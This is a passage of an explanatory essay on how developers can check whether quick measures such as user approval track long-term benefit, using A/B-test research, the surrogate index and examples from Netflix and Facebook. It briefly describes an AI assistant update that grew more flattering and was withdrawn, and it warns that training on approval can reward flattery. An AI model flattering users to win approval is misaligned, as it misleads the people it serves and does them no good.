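Most of the evidence on AI ratings and results is of the middle kind, since it compares users or conversations. The correlation of 0.85 across seven voice assistants is closer to the strongest kind, but it comes from comparing unrelated products on general tests rather than successive versions on what they did for users. Medicine often falls short of its own standard too. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 American cancer-drug approvals based on surrogates. Of these approvals, 61 percent had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival.

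### How technology firms choose a proxy

Technology companies run far more experiments than medical researchers do, which is a big advantage. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 past A/B tests of a recommendation system. For each test, they took the change's effect on a long-term outcome and on three quick measures that experts thought relevant. They then looked for the combination of quick measures whose effects best tracked the long-term effects across tests. An AI developer needs this same kind of association, measured across updates.

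Under their assumptions, if *ρ* is now the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome, then

chance that both effects have the same sign = 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π

The chance that a measure gets the sign of a change's effect right is 50 percent if its correlation with the true outcome is 0, 67 percent if it is 0.5, and 82 percent if it is 0.85. The best combination of measures that Tripuraneni and colleagues found had a correlation of 0.30, which gives about 60 percent. That figure partly reflects noise in the experiments, and it counts many changes that do almost nothing, where getting the sign wrong matters little. One of the three original measures seemed a reasonable choice but had a correlation of only 0.03.

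Comparing the measured effects directly would have made the proxies look better than they were. If a test happens to put more contented people in the group with the new version, that group will probably do better on both the proxy and the long-term outcome. Across many tests, these chance differences look like a link between the two effects. In a simulated example from the paper, the true correlation is 0.2, but the raw correlation would be about 0.53 because the noise in the two measurements is strongly correlated. One remedy is to split each test's users randomly into two halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.

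Another method needs fewer past experiments. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use a dataset of people's short-term and long-term outcomes to predict long-term outcomes from short-term ones. They then run the experiment just long enough to observe the short-term outcomes, predict each person's long-term outcome, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

They tested this on a job-training program in Riverside, California, with nine years of follow-up. The program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period, but by 11.7 points over the first six quarters. The researchers built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments to predict later employment. From Riverside's first six quarters, it predicted an average nine-year gain of 6.1 points. Unlike trainees'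 opinions, which had been a poor guide to such programs, several early records combined in the right proportions were a good one. But the index predicted a gain of only 1.1 points from the first quarter alone, so the researchers needed the nine-year results to find out how much early data was enough.

The method assumes that the short-term outcomes capture the program's whole effect, as Prentice required, and predict later outcomes in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate the danger. Among informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales, but clickbait attracts clicks that don't lead to sales. Athey and colleagues expect that adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, would reduce the error. Flattery could similarly win approval without benefiting the user. A developer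 might therefore combine thumbs-ups with corrections, the edits users keep, and their answers to a question asked a week later.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who largely agreed that quick measures rarely get the direction of an effect wrong. In 200 Netflix tests, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence against expecting the paradox everywhere. But these tests mostly compared an early measure of use or revenue with a later one, and people can keep using a product that does them no good.

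The exceptions are also worrying for AI, because they tend to involve changes to content quality. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. An update that makes an assistant more flattering is more like this change than a typical Netflix test.

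### What an AI developer would need

To use these methods, an AI developer would need a collection of past updates, each tested on randomly assigned users. Each test would have to measure approval early and benefit months later, using something other than users' opinions to measure benefit.

The number of updates matters more than the number of users, once each test is large enough. By a standard formula, if the correlation across updates were 0.5, it would take about 16 updates for the confidence interval to exclude zero. With a correlation of 0.9, meeting the German agency's standard would take about 85. Noise in the measured effects would raise both numbers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so major updates alone would not be enough. Small experimental variants could supply the rest. Sigerson and colleagues say that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments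 a year, although few last longer than three months.

The collection should include bad updates as well as good ones. Companies usually stop a test early if the results look terrible, so they have little long-term data on the versions most useful for learning when a proxy fails. OpenAI rightly withdrew its most flattering GPT-4o update within days, so nobody could learn its effects after six months of use. The updates should also be of similar kinds, because approval may follow benefit closely across updates that improve coding but not at all across updates that change the assistant's tone.

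A proxy that worked for past updates may stop working once a developer starts optimizing for it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day seven, activity that day will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. Training on approval can break the relationship in the same way, and more thoroughly. A developer would therefore need to keep some long experiments running for as long as it trained on the proxy, and include newly trained versions in them.
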